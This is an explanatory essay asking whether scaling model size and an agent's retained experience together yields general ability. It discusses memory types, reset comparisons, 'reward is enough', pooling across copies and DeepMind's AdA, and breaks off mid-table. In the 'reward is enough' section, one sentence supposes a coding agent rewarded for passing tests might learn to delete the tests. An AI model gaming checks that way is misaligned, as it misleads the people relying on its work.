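# Does scaling model size and experience produce general cognitive ability in agents with memory?

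## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The joint scaling claim is that AI agents will become steadily more general if their underlying models and the experience they gather and keep grow together. An agent here is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web, and using each result to choose its next step.

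Until recently, developers improved such models mostly by making them bigger and training them on more data. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit this approach with scores above 90% on standard examinations such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. But they see a wide gap between those scores and usefulness in long, changing, real-world work, and they propose memory as a way to close it. Researchers released hundreds of papers on memory in 2025.

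Spatial scaling means enlarging the model, chiefly by adding parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how a model turns input into output. A "72B" model has 72 billion of them. Temporal scaling means increasing how much an agent experiences and retains, through more interaction, longer memory, and more consolidation. Consolidation turns records of single episodes into compact, reusable knowledge or skill.

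### A weak claim and a strong one

Arguments about scaling often switch between a weak claim and a much stronger one. The weak scaling claim is that error falls predictably as resources grow. The strong scaling claim is that new and more general abilities appear as error falls. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, the newsletter writer jimchris makes nearly the same distinction for robotics, and treats rising average benchmark scores as important but separate from the main dispute, which is whether scale reliably brings qualitatively different abilities.

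"Predictably" usually means that the error follows a power law, a relation in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. For an error ε and a resource x, such as parameters or hours of recorded experience, the usual form is

ε(x) = ε₀ + a · x^(−α)

where ε₀ is the error that no amount of x removes, a is a constant, and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. With α = 0.1, doubling x removes about 7% of the removable error, and halving that error takes roughly a thousand times as much x. A power law promises steady progress at a steeply rising price.

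The spatial half of the weak claim has decent support for agents. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to imitate an agent's behaviour or predict its environment follow the same types of power laws as language models. They used fixed datasets, so the result does not cover an agent that keeps adding to its own experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate "memory scaling law" for that case, with experience and storage among the resources.

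Neither curve would establish the strong claim, because average error can fall smoothly while an agent merely gets better at what it could already do. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) adds that the usual plots leave out time. A system with unlimited time can find the right answer by brute-force search without having learned anything, so a plot of accuracy against model size may reward "savantry over intelligence", and learning has to be measured by speed instead. According to one of the paper's theorems, if past data make a solver faster, it must have taken in at least the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up, in bits, from those data, so an eightfold speed-up needs at least three bits. The paper would therefore score agents by successes per unit of time or computation. This matters for memory because a good note often saves time without changing whether the job gets done.

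### An agent that returns to the same codebase

For example, a company might run a coding agent on the same payments software every Monday. On the first Monday, its task is to fix a bug. The tests keep failing, and after forty minutes of trial and error the agent works out that they need a local database running. It also finds that a module that looks unused is part of a nightly job. Temporal scaling depends on whether and where the agent has stored those two discoveries by the second Monday.

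During the first session they sit in the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. Once that text includes the explanation for the failing tests, the agent stops repeating the mistake. This is in-context learning, which means improving from information in the model's current input or internal state while the weights stay unchanged. It is fast and needs no training. But the window empties when the session closes, so a week later a plain agent will spend another forty minutes on the database. A longer window only postpones the problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also points out that performance can drop as the text gets longer, even when all of it still fits.

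A memory-augmented agent carries information from past interactions into later decisions. The simplest way to do this is with an external store, which sits outside the model and which the agent reads when needed. For the coding agent, this could be a text file with the line "start the local database before running tests". People can read, correct and delete entries in such a file, and it can grow without changes to the model. But a note helps only if the agent finds it, puts it in the context window and acts on it, and by the fiftieth Monday the useful line may sit under several hundred others. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where a record survives but ranks too low in the search results to matter.

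The developers could instead create parametric memory by training the model on transcripts of its past Mondays, adjusting either its own weights or a small add-on module. The model can then use what it learned without looking anything up, and may apply it beyond the original incident, perhaps to other services that must be running before a test. But the developers have less control over this kind of memory, because an experience spread across millions of numbers is hard to locate or erase, and repeated updates can damage older abilities. Continual learning, which means learning new things over a long period without losing old ones, is difficult largely for this reason. Parametric memory includes only changes that come from experience after deployment, not the weights the model was deployed with.

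Some systems also keep the model's intermediate calculations and reuse them later. These internal states take less computation to process than text, but they work only with the model that produced them, and people can hardly inspect them.

Consolidation can happen in any lasting store. After five Mondays, the coding agent's file might hold five separate accounts of failed tests. The agent could keep them all, reduce them to one fact (the tests need a database), or write a script that starts the database automatically. Each step from accounts to fact to script makes the experience easier to reuse but discards some of the circumstances. If the team changes databases in week six, the script breaks, and the record of why it was written may be gone.

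### Where "spatial" and "temporal" come from

The vocabulary comes from someone who was arguing a different case. Tianqiao Chen, founder of the Chinese technology and investment company Shanda Group, spoke at a symposium on AI for science in San Francisco in October 2025, and zhangxinyue (2025), in *Tianqiao Chen Unveils Vision of "Discoverative Intelligence" to Redefine AGI*, reproduced the full text. Chen described today's AI as a "spatial structure", a massive set of static parameters that fits a "snapshot" of the world. Each time such a model finishes an answer its computation stops, and the next one begins from zero. He set against it the brain's "temporal structure", a system that runs continuously and manages information as time passes. Such a system, he said, needs five capabilities:

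- ongoing internal activity, even without input
- long-term memory, including selective forgetting
- causal reasoning
- a world model, meaning an internal simulation that predicts what will happen
- metacognition (keeping track of its own uncertainty) together with a drive to explore

Chen's list sets out design requirements, whereas temporal scaling is an amount of experience. Of his five capabilities, only long-term memory corresponds closely to temporal scaling. An agent could accumulate ten years of logs and still have no causal reasoning in Chen's sense. Chen describes the disagreement as whether the five capabilities emerge from extreme scale or have to be built first. He thinks they have to be built first, while the strong scaling claim is much closer to the view that they emerge from scale.

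In the speech he said that structure and scale are "not mutually exclusive" paths, comparing structure to a steering wheel and scale to an engine. The Chen Institute's *Serial Entrepreneur Tianqiao Chen Presents Vision for Discoverative Intelligence at AIAS 2025* puts the claim more strongly, stating that AI that makes discoveries requires engineers to build time-aware structure, "not just add parameters". He seems to propose temporal structure instead of scaling as the main approach, while still using scale to add power.

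Chen also has a commercial interest in memory. Qian (2025), in *China's EverMind Launches Open-Source Long-Term Memory System for AI Agents*, reported that EverMind, which Shanda's research team incubated, had released a memory system for agents three weeks after the speech. According to zhangxinyue (2025), in *TCCI-backed EverMind Unveils EverMemOS, a Brain-Inspired Long-Term Memory System*, the spatial and temporal contrast inspired the product. So Chen supplies the terms, but it would be a mistake to count him as a supporter of the joint claim.

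### Whose claim it is

No published work appears to state the joint scaling claim in full. It combines several narrower positions.

The closest to a full statement of the claim is in *MiroThinker* (2025), a paper from the team at MiroMind, another of Chen's companies, which names him as its founder (MiroMind, 2026). The paper presents a research agent that the team scaled in model size, context length, and interaction depth, meaning how often the agent goes back and forth with its tools. The models have 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters and can make up to 600 tool calls on one task. The paper reports that performance "improves predictably" as interaction deepens, much as it does with a larger model or a longer context. That is a weak scaling claim with both a spatial and a temporal part. But the interaction takes place within a single task, and the agent's record starts afresh with each question,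 so the paper doesn't show whether experience from earlier tasks improves performance on later ones.

The part of the claim about lasting experience comes from other sources. Databricks, a data infrastructure company, uses "memory scaling" to mean that an agent's performance improves as its external memory grows, and calls this an axis complementary to model size. *Experience Scaling* (2025) argues that the number of people limits the supply of new human-written text, while the number of deployed models is growing fast and developers leave most of the data from those models' interactions unused. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement-learning researchers, have argued more broadly that agents should learn mainly from their own experience.

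All of this could be true even if the two kinds of scaling were independent, each adding its own increment. "Joint" suggests that they also interact, and *MMLA* (2026) describes how they might. For a model of capability c, let G*(c) be the benefit it could get from a perfect memory policy, and let ε_Q(c) be its error in judging how well a given action will turn out. If stronger models get more out of correct memories and also judge actions more accurately, G* rises with c while ε_Q falls, and memory becomes more valuable as models improve. *MMLA* offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it.

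A larger model may instead guess at once that the failing tests need a database, so the note helps it very little. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* says that knowledge from training can reduce what the store has to hold, while a better ability to interpret and combine entries can make the same store more useful. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a general fact about software and a private fact about this company's nightly job, which no amount of training on public text would reveal.

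### Better at one task, better at others, or general

Suppose the coding agent does better on the tenth Monday than on the first. The modest interpretation is that it has improved only at maintaining this codebase, because it has notes on it.

Transfer is better performance on a new task because of experience with a different one. Fixing a near-copy of last week's bug shows hardly any transfer, fixing an unfamiliar bug in the same code shows more, and doing better on another company's software because of a general habit of checking which services the tests depend on shows the most. Experience can also make performance worse, which is called negative transfer, when the agent applies an old procedure to a task that only looks similar. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reviews studies in which raw records of past attempts caused negative transfer but more abstract lessons in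 the same settings did not.

Generality is broader still. It means competence across many unrelated kinds of task, including ones that nobody had in mind when building the agent. Transfer from one codebase to another is not enough. To measure generality, researchers sometimes look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The strong claim is about generality, so improvement on one task is only weak evidence for it.

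Some popular evidence does not support even the modest interpretation. EverMind advertised its system with scores of 92.3% on LoCoMo and 82% on LongMemEval-S, two benchmarks for long-term memory. In these tests, a system receives a long conversation history and answers questions about it. A high score shows that the system can find what someone told it, which is useful, but it does not show that the agent has become better at doing anything.

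To find out whether experience has improved an agent's work, researchers can use a reset comparison. It runs the same agent on the same task twice, once with its accumulated experience and once after wiping that experience. The difference in score is the contribution of the experience:

ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

Suppose the coding agent fixes 40% of its bugs on the first Monday and 70% on the tenth. If a copy without notes fixes 55% of the same bugs on the tenth Monday, the notes account for only 15 points of the 30-point gain. The other 15 points have a different cause, perhaps an easier batch of bugs or an upgrade to the underlying model.

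An experimenter wipes the context window by opening a new session, an external store by emptying it or blocking access to it, and parametric memory by restoring the weights from before the updates. Everything else should stay equal, including the tools, the amount of text the model may read and the computation it may use, because an agent with notes often also gets more text and more computation. If the agent has several kinds of memory, even a positive difference with these controls does not show which one caused it.

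A single reset comparison tests only the part of the claim about experience. Testing the part about model size as well would require repeating the comparison at several model sizes, on tasks unlike those that supplied the experience. If the benefit of experience grows with model size, that would support the idea that the two kinds of scaling reinforce each other. If the benefit shrinks, larger models are making the experience redundant.

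## Why scale and experience might produce general ability

The arguments for the separate parts of the joint scaling claim fit together as five premises:

1. **Prediction.** A large enough network, trained on varied enough data, predicts best by learning general structure.
2. **Data.** Human text is running out, so further gains need data that agents generate themselves.
3. **Reward.** In a rich environment, even a simple goal demands many different skills.
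4. **Pooling.** Many deployed copies of an agent can merge what each of them learns.
5. **Brains.** Animals combine a fast memory for episodes with a slow learner of general knowledge, and the same combination should work in machines.

The claim could hold without the premise about pooling or the comparison with brains. Without the first premise, though, we would have little reason to expect a larger model to be more general rather than just better informed.

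### Prediction and general structure

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best-known case for the first premise in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of internet text, but it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern took this as support for a "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once engineers have an architecture that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

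Gwern's argument depends on which solution takes a network the least space to store. He guesses that a network could memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so on a small dataset memorising takes less space. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and internet-scale text contains too many sums to memorise. At some point the most compact way to predict them all is to learn to add. Gwern applies the same reasoning to learning itself. If the data contain countless tasks that differ slightly from each other, learning how to pick up a task starts to take less space than learning each one separately.

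Gwern traces a model's progress in bits per character, a measure of how badly it predicts text. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning the letter frequencies lowers that to about 5, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. He estimates that people reach about 0.7. Later improvements each lower the figure very little. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person lowers it by less than 0.02 bits, though readers would notice a mistake. Gwern concludes that reasoning and common sense lie mostly in the last few tenths of a bit, where progress looks tiny on a graph.

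This argument is an attempt to derive the strong scaling claim from the weak one. As error falls smoothly, reducing it further requires increasingly general abilities. The argument can't be used to predict which abilities will appear or when. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively.

He also lists ways the premise could fail. There may not be enough text to teach the subtle things, or the necessary models may be impossibly large. The architecture may be incapable of abstraction, or a network may keep absorbing facts without ever needing to reason. He concluded from GPT-3 that these worries were mostly unfounded, but he later raised one that is harder to dismiss. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he notes that even GPT-2 seems to beat people at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), yet does far worse than they do on real tasks.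 If so, a model can match people's average prediction error without reaching human-level understanding, contrary to what the 2020 essay implied. He suggests that people may be better at predicting the tokens that matter most. In that case, better prediction could still lead to understanding, but average error would be a poor measure of a model's progress.

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues for scale from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built human knowledge into their programs, but more general methods that used far more computation eventually outperformed those programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without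 limit, and that engineers should build in only the means of discovering things. Tianqiao Chen holds nearly the opposite view, that engineers must first build several cognitive capabilities.

Sutton's cases show that general methods outperform hand-built ones, but not that general methods produce general systems. The machine that beat Kasparov, for example, could only play chess. His lesson is a good reason to prefer scale to hand-built structure. It may even count against some memory systems, because a learned method tends to replace human contributions such as a note format designed by engineers.

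### When human data run out

The first premise assumes a supply of varied data. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data in mathematics, coding and science that could still improve a strong model. Human data also does not contain new theorems or inventions. Silver and Sutton therefore propose reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, using data it produces by acting. This data can get harder as the agent improves, whereas the agent will outgrow any fixed method of generating artificial data.

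They expect agents of this kind to have four features:

- **Streams.** The agent has one long course of experience, lasting months or years, and carries information across all of it.
- **Grounded actions and observations.** The agent acts through computer interfaces, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through conversation.
- **Grounded rewards.** The reward comes from what happens in the world, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a material, and not from a person's opinion of an answer beforehand.
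- **Planning from experience.** The agent predicts what its own actions will lead to, and may reason in ways that people don't.

The first of these is almost the same as temporal scaling. Grounded rewards matter because an agent that relies on a human judge can't learn a good strategy if the judge fails to see that it is good.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Silver and Sutton also write that AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, showed "impressive and potentially unlimited scalability" with network size, amount of experience and thinking time. This is the closest they come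 to claiming that scaling model size and experience together produces general ability.

Silver and Sutton note, however, that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulation, where problems are closed and have an exact reward, to reality, where problems are open and have many vague rewards. AlphaProof could learn from a hundred million attempts because software checked each one reliably and with little computation. The coding agent that maintains payments software has only 52 Mondays a year to learn from, and on some of them nobody will know for months whether its fix was good. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world feedback can be slow. A new drug still needs long trials, and they suggest that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement.

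The data premise could fail in two ways. Human data might last longer than Silver and Sutton think, and they give no figures for how much is left. Or the data might run out, but experience might replace it only in areas like formal mathematics, where results are easy to check. The second risk seems more serious, because a shortage of text is not evidence that anything else can replace it.

### One reward, many skills

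Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the place and mislead rivals about it. They also argue that the choice of reward matters less in a richer environment. To do really well, an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

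They describe the agent with a simple formula:

A_t = α(H_t), where H_t = O₁, A₁, …, O_t

At time t, the agent α chooses an action A_t based on its history H_t of observations and actions. A larger model widens the range of functions from history to action that α can implement, and more experience, if the agent keeps it, lengthens the usable part of H_t. Silver and colleagues also explain why a large model alone would not be enough. A rich world contains far more knowledge than any agent can hold, and which part the agent will need depends on where it ends up. For example, a person born in the Arctic has to know about polar bears, while a person born in Africa has to know about lions.

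The weak point in this argument is the step from saying that an agent needs these skills to saying that it will learn them. An agent that maximised reward in a rich environment would have them, but a real agent may fall far short of the maximum. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests could learn to fix software or to delete the tests. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee on how much experience learning would take, and they accept that people could construct environments in which learning fails. They present the practical part of their argument as a conjecture.

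In *Scalar reward is not enough*, the best-known published reply, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that reward can account for knowledge, learning and imitation, but they object to combining every aim into a single number. Suppose a coding agent can choose between a fix that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, one that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a compromise that scores 4 on both. If the reward is a weighted average, one of the extreme fixes always gets at least 5, so the agent never picks the compromise, even if the team wants it. A different formula, such as scoring each fix by its lower mark, would select the compromise, so this example counts against weighted averages more than against single numbers in general. Vamplew and colleagues add that some preferences, such as ranking fixes by safety and using speed only to break ties, can't be expressed as a single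 number.

The critics' more relevant argument is that an agent that has only ever seen one reward signal has no basis for adapting when that signal changes significantly. An agent that records speed, safety and cost separately could learn about all three at once and switch almost immediately when its priorities change. General ability includes coping with new goals, so this is a problem for the strong claim, although the problem is the form of the reward and not learning from experience. Silver and Sutton later conceded that pursuing one fixed signal doesn't seem likely to produce an AI that users can direct. They suggested a reward that picks and combines signals according to what the user wants, though its output is still a single number.

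*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "reward is enough" from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which is that a reward can express any goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that one common type of reward cannot express some tasks. This limits which goals designers can specify, but the squirrel argument requires only one sufficiently demanding goal.

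### Merging what many copies learn

A single agent gathers experience slowly, but a company can run thousands of copies of it. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out that copies of a model, unlike human workers, could "amalgamate their learnings". If each copy learned its own job, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence without further algorithmic advances. This depends on first solving continual learning, which he expected to take years.

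In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) passes on a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge about how this might work. Specialised agents would do jobs, then return what they had learned to a central model, which would absorb it in batches through distillation (training one model on the outputs of others). With an external store, the agents could instead write to a shared set of notes.

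Patel also makes the main counter-argument. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies.

How fast the returns fall depends on how rare the useful lessons are. Let p_i be the probability that any one copy comes across lesson i, and suppose that copies have independent experiences. Then after n copies, the next one can expect to find this many lessons that are new to all of them:

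Σ p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ

If a lesson comes up in one deployment out of a hundred, a thousand copies will almost certainly have found it, since the chance that all of them missed it is about 1 in 23,000. But if it comes up in one out of a million, a thousand copies have only a 0.1% chance of having found it, and another thousand would nearly double that chance. One reader made this argument in reply to Patel in the comments at Dwarkesh Podcast, accepting his point for consulting but arguing that in AI research even the billionth copy would still see important new things.

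There is little direct evidence on whether agents learn fewer new things as they gain experience. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes "memory cards" while solving spatial problems. On later passes through the problems, it often duplicated cards it already had, so the developers let it write new ones only on the first pass. This is a form of diminishing novelty, but it comes from one agent repeating the same problems, and deployed copies would face different ones.

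Pooling could also fail because lessons from one setting don't apply in others. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and stresses that the answer depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides. A lesson like that helps in her laboratory but is useless to most other copies. The coding agent's discovery about the nightly job is similar. But its habit of checking which services the tests depend on could help everywhere, and only lessons of that kind contribute to general ability.

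### Two memory systems in the brain

The last premise, about how the two kinds of scaling might fit together, comes from complementary learning systems theory. According to this theory, the hippocampus quickly records individual episodes, while the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge from many experiences. The brain needs both because one learner can't do both jobs well. If the neocortex learned as fast as the hippocampus, new memories would interfere with old knowledge, so the hippocampus replays episodes to it over time. In a memory-augmented agent, the external store corresponds roughly to the hippocampus, the weights to the neocortex, and training on stored episodes to replay.

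*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for pairing the two in machines. It starts from old experiments in which rats that were not hungry explored a maze and ignored the food in it, but went straight to the food when they were hungry later. The rats had learned something of no use to them at the time. Neural networks are bad at this. A model that learns from "Plato taught Aristotle" to say whom Plato taught may be unable to say who taught Aristotle, although it answers easily with the sentence in front of it. When Lampinen and colleagues gave a model access to the original episodes, it did better on many tests of this type. But they used "oracle" retrieval, which supplies relevant episodes without the agent having to find them, so the result shows how a good memory could help but doesn't establish how well existing search tools would work.

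Keeping full records of episodes partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, because the records still contain details that were irrelevant to the old goal but may matter for a new one. Consolidation tends to remove these details. *Why the Brain Consolidates* (2026) proposes that consolidation helps generalisation by discarding whatever does not predict outcomes, while the hippocampus may keep the details. An agent that deleted its records after each round of consolidation could not go back to them when its goal changed.

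More consolidation doesn't always improve generalisation. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, built a mathematical model with three parts: a "teacher" that represents the environment, a "notebook" that stores examples exactly, and a "student" that learns slowly from replays of the notebook. With a perfectly predictable teacher, more replay always improved the student's performance on new cases. With moderate noise, replay helped at first, but too much did harm because the student began to learn the noise. With a very noisy teacher, any replay could make performance worse. They conclude that a brain should consolidate a memory only when doing so helps generalisation. For agents, this means that temporal scaling has to involve more than increasing every component.

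The analogy supports a division of labour between two kinds of memory, but not the idea that enlarging both produces general intelligence, because the theory doesn't predict what happens as they grow. Rats also have a hippocampus and a neocortex, so having both systems isn't enough for general intelligence. The neuroscience is also less settled than summaries for AI researchers tend to suggest. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there isn't enough evidence for two systems that differ in the speed and stability of their memories.

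### Which premises experiments can test

Researchers can test the prediction premise by training models of several sizes on more and less varied data, then trying them on kinds of tasks left out of training. Another commenter at Dwarkesh Podcast proposed a similar test for agents, checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once deployed. To test pooling, researchers can merge the experience of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and measure how well a new copy does jobs that none of the copies has done.

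The data premise depends partly on how much useful human text remains, which researchers can only estimate. They can test the other part, whether practice in a domain where answers are easy to check, such as formal proof, improves work in domains where they are not. No result from neuroscience would settle what machines can do, but researchers can test the engineering version of the argument from brains by comparing how agents perform after losing their external store, their weight updates or both.

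"Reward is enough" is the hardest to test because its defenders can always blame an agent's failure to develop broad skills on an environment that was too simple or a learning algorithm that was too weak. An experiment could refute a narrower version by keeping one reward fixed, making the environment steadily richer, and then measuring how quickly the agent adapts to a different reward.

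## Training agents with memory on very many tasks

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually teaches an agent one task. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on very many tasks, with only a few attempts at each, so that it learns how to learn new ones. In the memory-based version, the agent learns a new task entirely in its memory while its weights stay fixed. This lets researchers vary the size of the model, the length of its memory and the variety of its experience within one system. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of such work, using DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA).

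### How memory becomes a learning procedure

One of AdA's test tasks asks the player to hold a black cube in a 3D world that contains no black cube. Two hidden rules govern the objects. One combination of objects creates the cube, while another destroys the things needed to make it, and a newcomer can only find out which is which by trying. Training on tasks of this kind has five steps:

1. **Sample a task.** The system picks a task and a number of trials, k, between one and six.
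2. **Run a trial.** The agent acts for 10 to 40 seconds, and its memory takes in what it sees, what it does and what reward it gets.
3. **Reset the world but keep the memory.** The objects go back to their starting places, the hidden rules stay the same, and the agent tries again.
4. **Wipe the memory.** After k trials the episode ends, and the agent begins its next task with an empty memory.
5. **Update the weights.** A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the reward over whole episodes, and the cycle continues with other tasks.

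The quantity that training tries to increase is roughly

J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^n(i,t) · r(i,t) ]

where θ stands for the weights, r(i,t) is the reward at step t of trial i, and n(i,t) counts the steps since the episode began. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over tasks and numbers of trials. The sum continues past the end of each trial, so a first trial that earns nothing but reveals the right combination can still raise J through the trials that follow. If the sum covered only one trial, the agent would have no reason to experiment for the sake of its next attempt.

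Because the right combination changes from task to task, the weights can store a procedure that works for most tasks but not the answer to each one. The agent might, for example, try a combination, keep track of the result and repeat whatever worked. The memory holds the facts that this procedure needs. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so any improvement between trials must come from the memory. In theory, such an agent can approach the best possible balance between gathering information and using it, but only for the range of tasks it was trained on.

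### AdA and its task space

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a system that generates 3D worlds. Each task combines a world with a goal and a set of rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The generator links several rules into a chain that leads to the goal, adds distracting objects and dead ends, and can hide some or all of the rules from the player. XLand 2.0 can produce over 10^40 tasks, but this number counts combinations of four shapes, three colours and a few relations such as "near" and "touching", so it is a poor measure of how much the tasks differ in kind.

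For its memory, AdA used a Transformer-XL, a variant of the network type behind large language models. The Transformer-XL stores its internal calculations from earlier steps and can use them later. With 300 stored steps and six layers, the agent can in theory use information from 1,800 steps back, about four minutes of play. Bauer and colleagues call this the effective memory length.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. In tests, two ways of choosing tasks clearly beat random selection. The first runs both the agent and a dummy agent that does nothing on each candidate task, and keeps the task only if the agent's results differ enough from the dummy's without being too good. The second keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent seems furthest from its best possible score, judged by errors in its own predictions of reward on the last trial. The archive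 worked best, especially when the agent had many trials.

The main single-player version had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the Transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at the game's normal speed.

Bauer and colleagues then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. This is much like a reset comparison, because the weights are the same and only the retained trials differ. AdA also did as well on its first trial as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

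In a comparison with a Transformer-XL version of the same size, a plain recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into one fixed-size state, could not adapt in these worlds. Letting it look up its own stored past states made up most of the difference. So the agent needed access to particular past moments, not only a summary of them.

In the comparison with people, 100 players attempted 30 hand-made tasks after 23 practice tasks. Each player met a given task with only one number of trials, because people's memories can't be reset between episodes. AdA's scores rose with extra trials at least as steeply as the players' did, especially in the first few trials. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to push two others together. Tasks like this are extremely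 rare in XLand, which suggests that AdA's learning procedure was limited by what it had practised. AdA adapted to new XLand tasks about as fast as people did, but it had practised for much longer, so the result doesn't show that it learned as efficiently overall.

### What happened when one factor grew

The scaling experiments measured performance on new tasks after varying one or two factors:

| Factor | Values tested | Result |
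|---|---|---|
| Network size | 6 to 265 million Transformer parameters | Larger networks scored higher, with the biggest gains when the agent had many trials |
| Memory length | 600, 1,800, 3,000 and 4,200 effective timesteps (80 seconds to 9 minutes) | Longer memories scored higher, again mostly with many trials |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, and the larger of two networks gained more from it |
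| Trials per training episode | Up to 6 or up to 24 | More trials in training improved later trials, especially with a longer memory |

The curves for network size and memory length are roughly straight on logarithmic axes, as a power law would predict. But the network sizes differ by a factor of only 44 and the memory lengths by a factor of 7, which are short ranges for establishing a power law. The gains were larger on AdA's harder tasks than on its typical ones.

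Larger networks gained more from extra trials, closing more of the remaining gap to a full score. This is the most relevant result for the joint scaling claim, and it suggests that model size and retained experience reinforce each other, at least over a few minutes. The evidence for memory length is weaker because Bauer and colleagues compared the four lengths only on a network with 23 million Transformer parameters. They didn't test whether a larger network makes better use of a longer memory.

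Enlarging one factor alone sometimes did nothing or made performance worse:

- **A larger network without a teacher.** Trained from scratch, the 265-million-parameter network did much worse than the 23-million one. It overtook the smaller network only when it spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating a small, already trained agent.
- **A longer memory without longer practice.** Quadrupling the effective memory to 7,200 steps brought no improvement when training episodes still had at most six trials. The agent had never learned to use the extra room.
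- **A larger network in a simple world.** When every task took place in an empty room, networks above 42 million parameters scored lower. In varied worlds, scores kept rising up to at least 75 million. The two groups learned from different teachers, which may explain part of the contrast.

Larger networks also need more computation per step. With the same total computation, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. The best size was about 57 million Transformer parameters. The researchers suspected that their software ran large networks inefficiently during play. When they counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks still performed better, but by less than before.

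These results support the joint scaling claim under some conditions. Increasing model size helped when the tasks were varied enough and training gave the network a good start, and memory helped when training included situations that required it.

A more basic limitation of AdA as evidence for temporal scaling is that its memory ends with each episode. Like the coding agent without notes, it can't use anything it worked out on an earlier task. Even its longest episodes lasted only about half an hour. Its only lasting learning took place in its weights during training. All its tasks, including the hand-made ones, also came from one family of simulated worlds.

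### The same recipe on robots and language models

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) later applied the method outside XLand, training a walking controller on randomly generated robot bodies. Like AdA, the controller uses a Transformer-XL and a memory that persists across trials. Simulated tests on ten real robot designs absent from training measured progress towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for controllers trained on each robot. As with AdA, a plain recurrent network trained the same way did much worse, scoring 0.37.

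The five seconds of practice added little on average, partly because the controller already adapts while walking. They helped most on a two-legged robot without ankles, where the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. The controller also worked on physical robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it switched to walking on the other three legs, although its training had not included locked knees. The controller therefore coped with a new problem, though still within the single skill of moving about.

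The clearest test of the training method itself comes from language models. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors. It had three attempts at each puzzle, kept the transcript of earlier attempts in its context window, and got reward for every success. A second copy trained on the same games with reward for single attempts only. The researchers then gave both copies two games that neither had trained on. These are the success rates on the third attempt:

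| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
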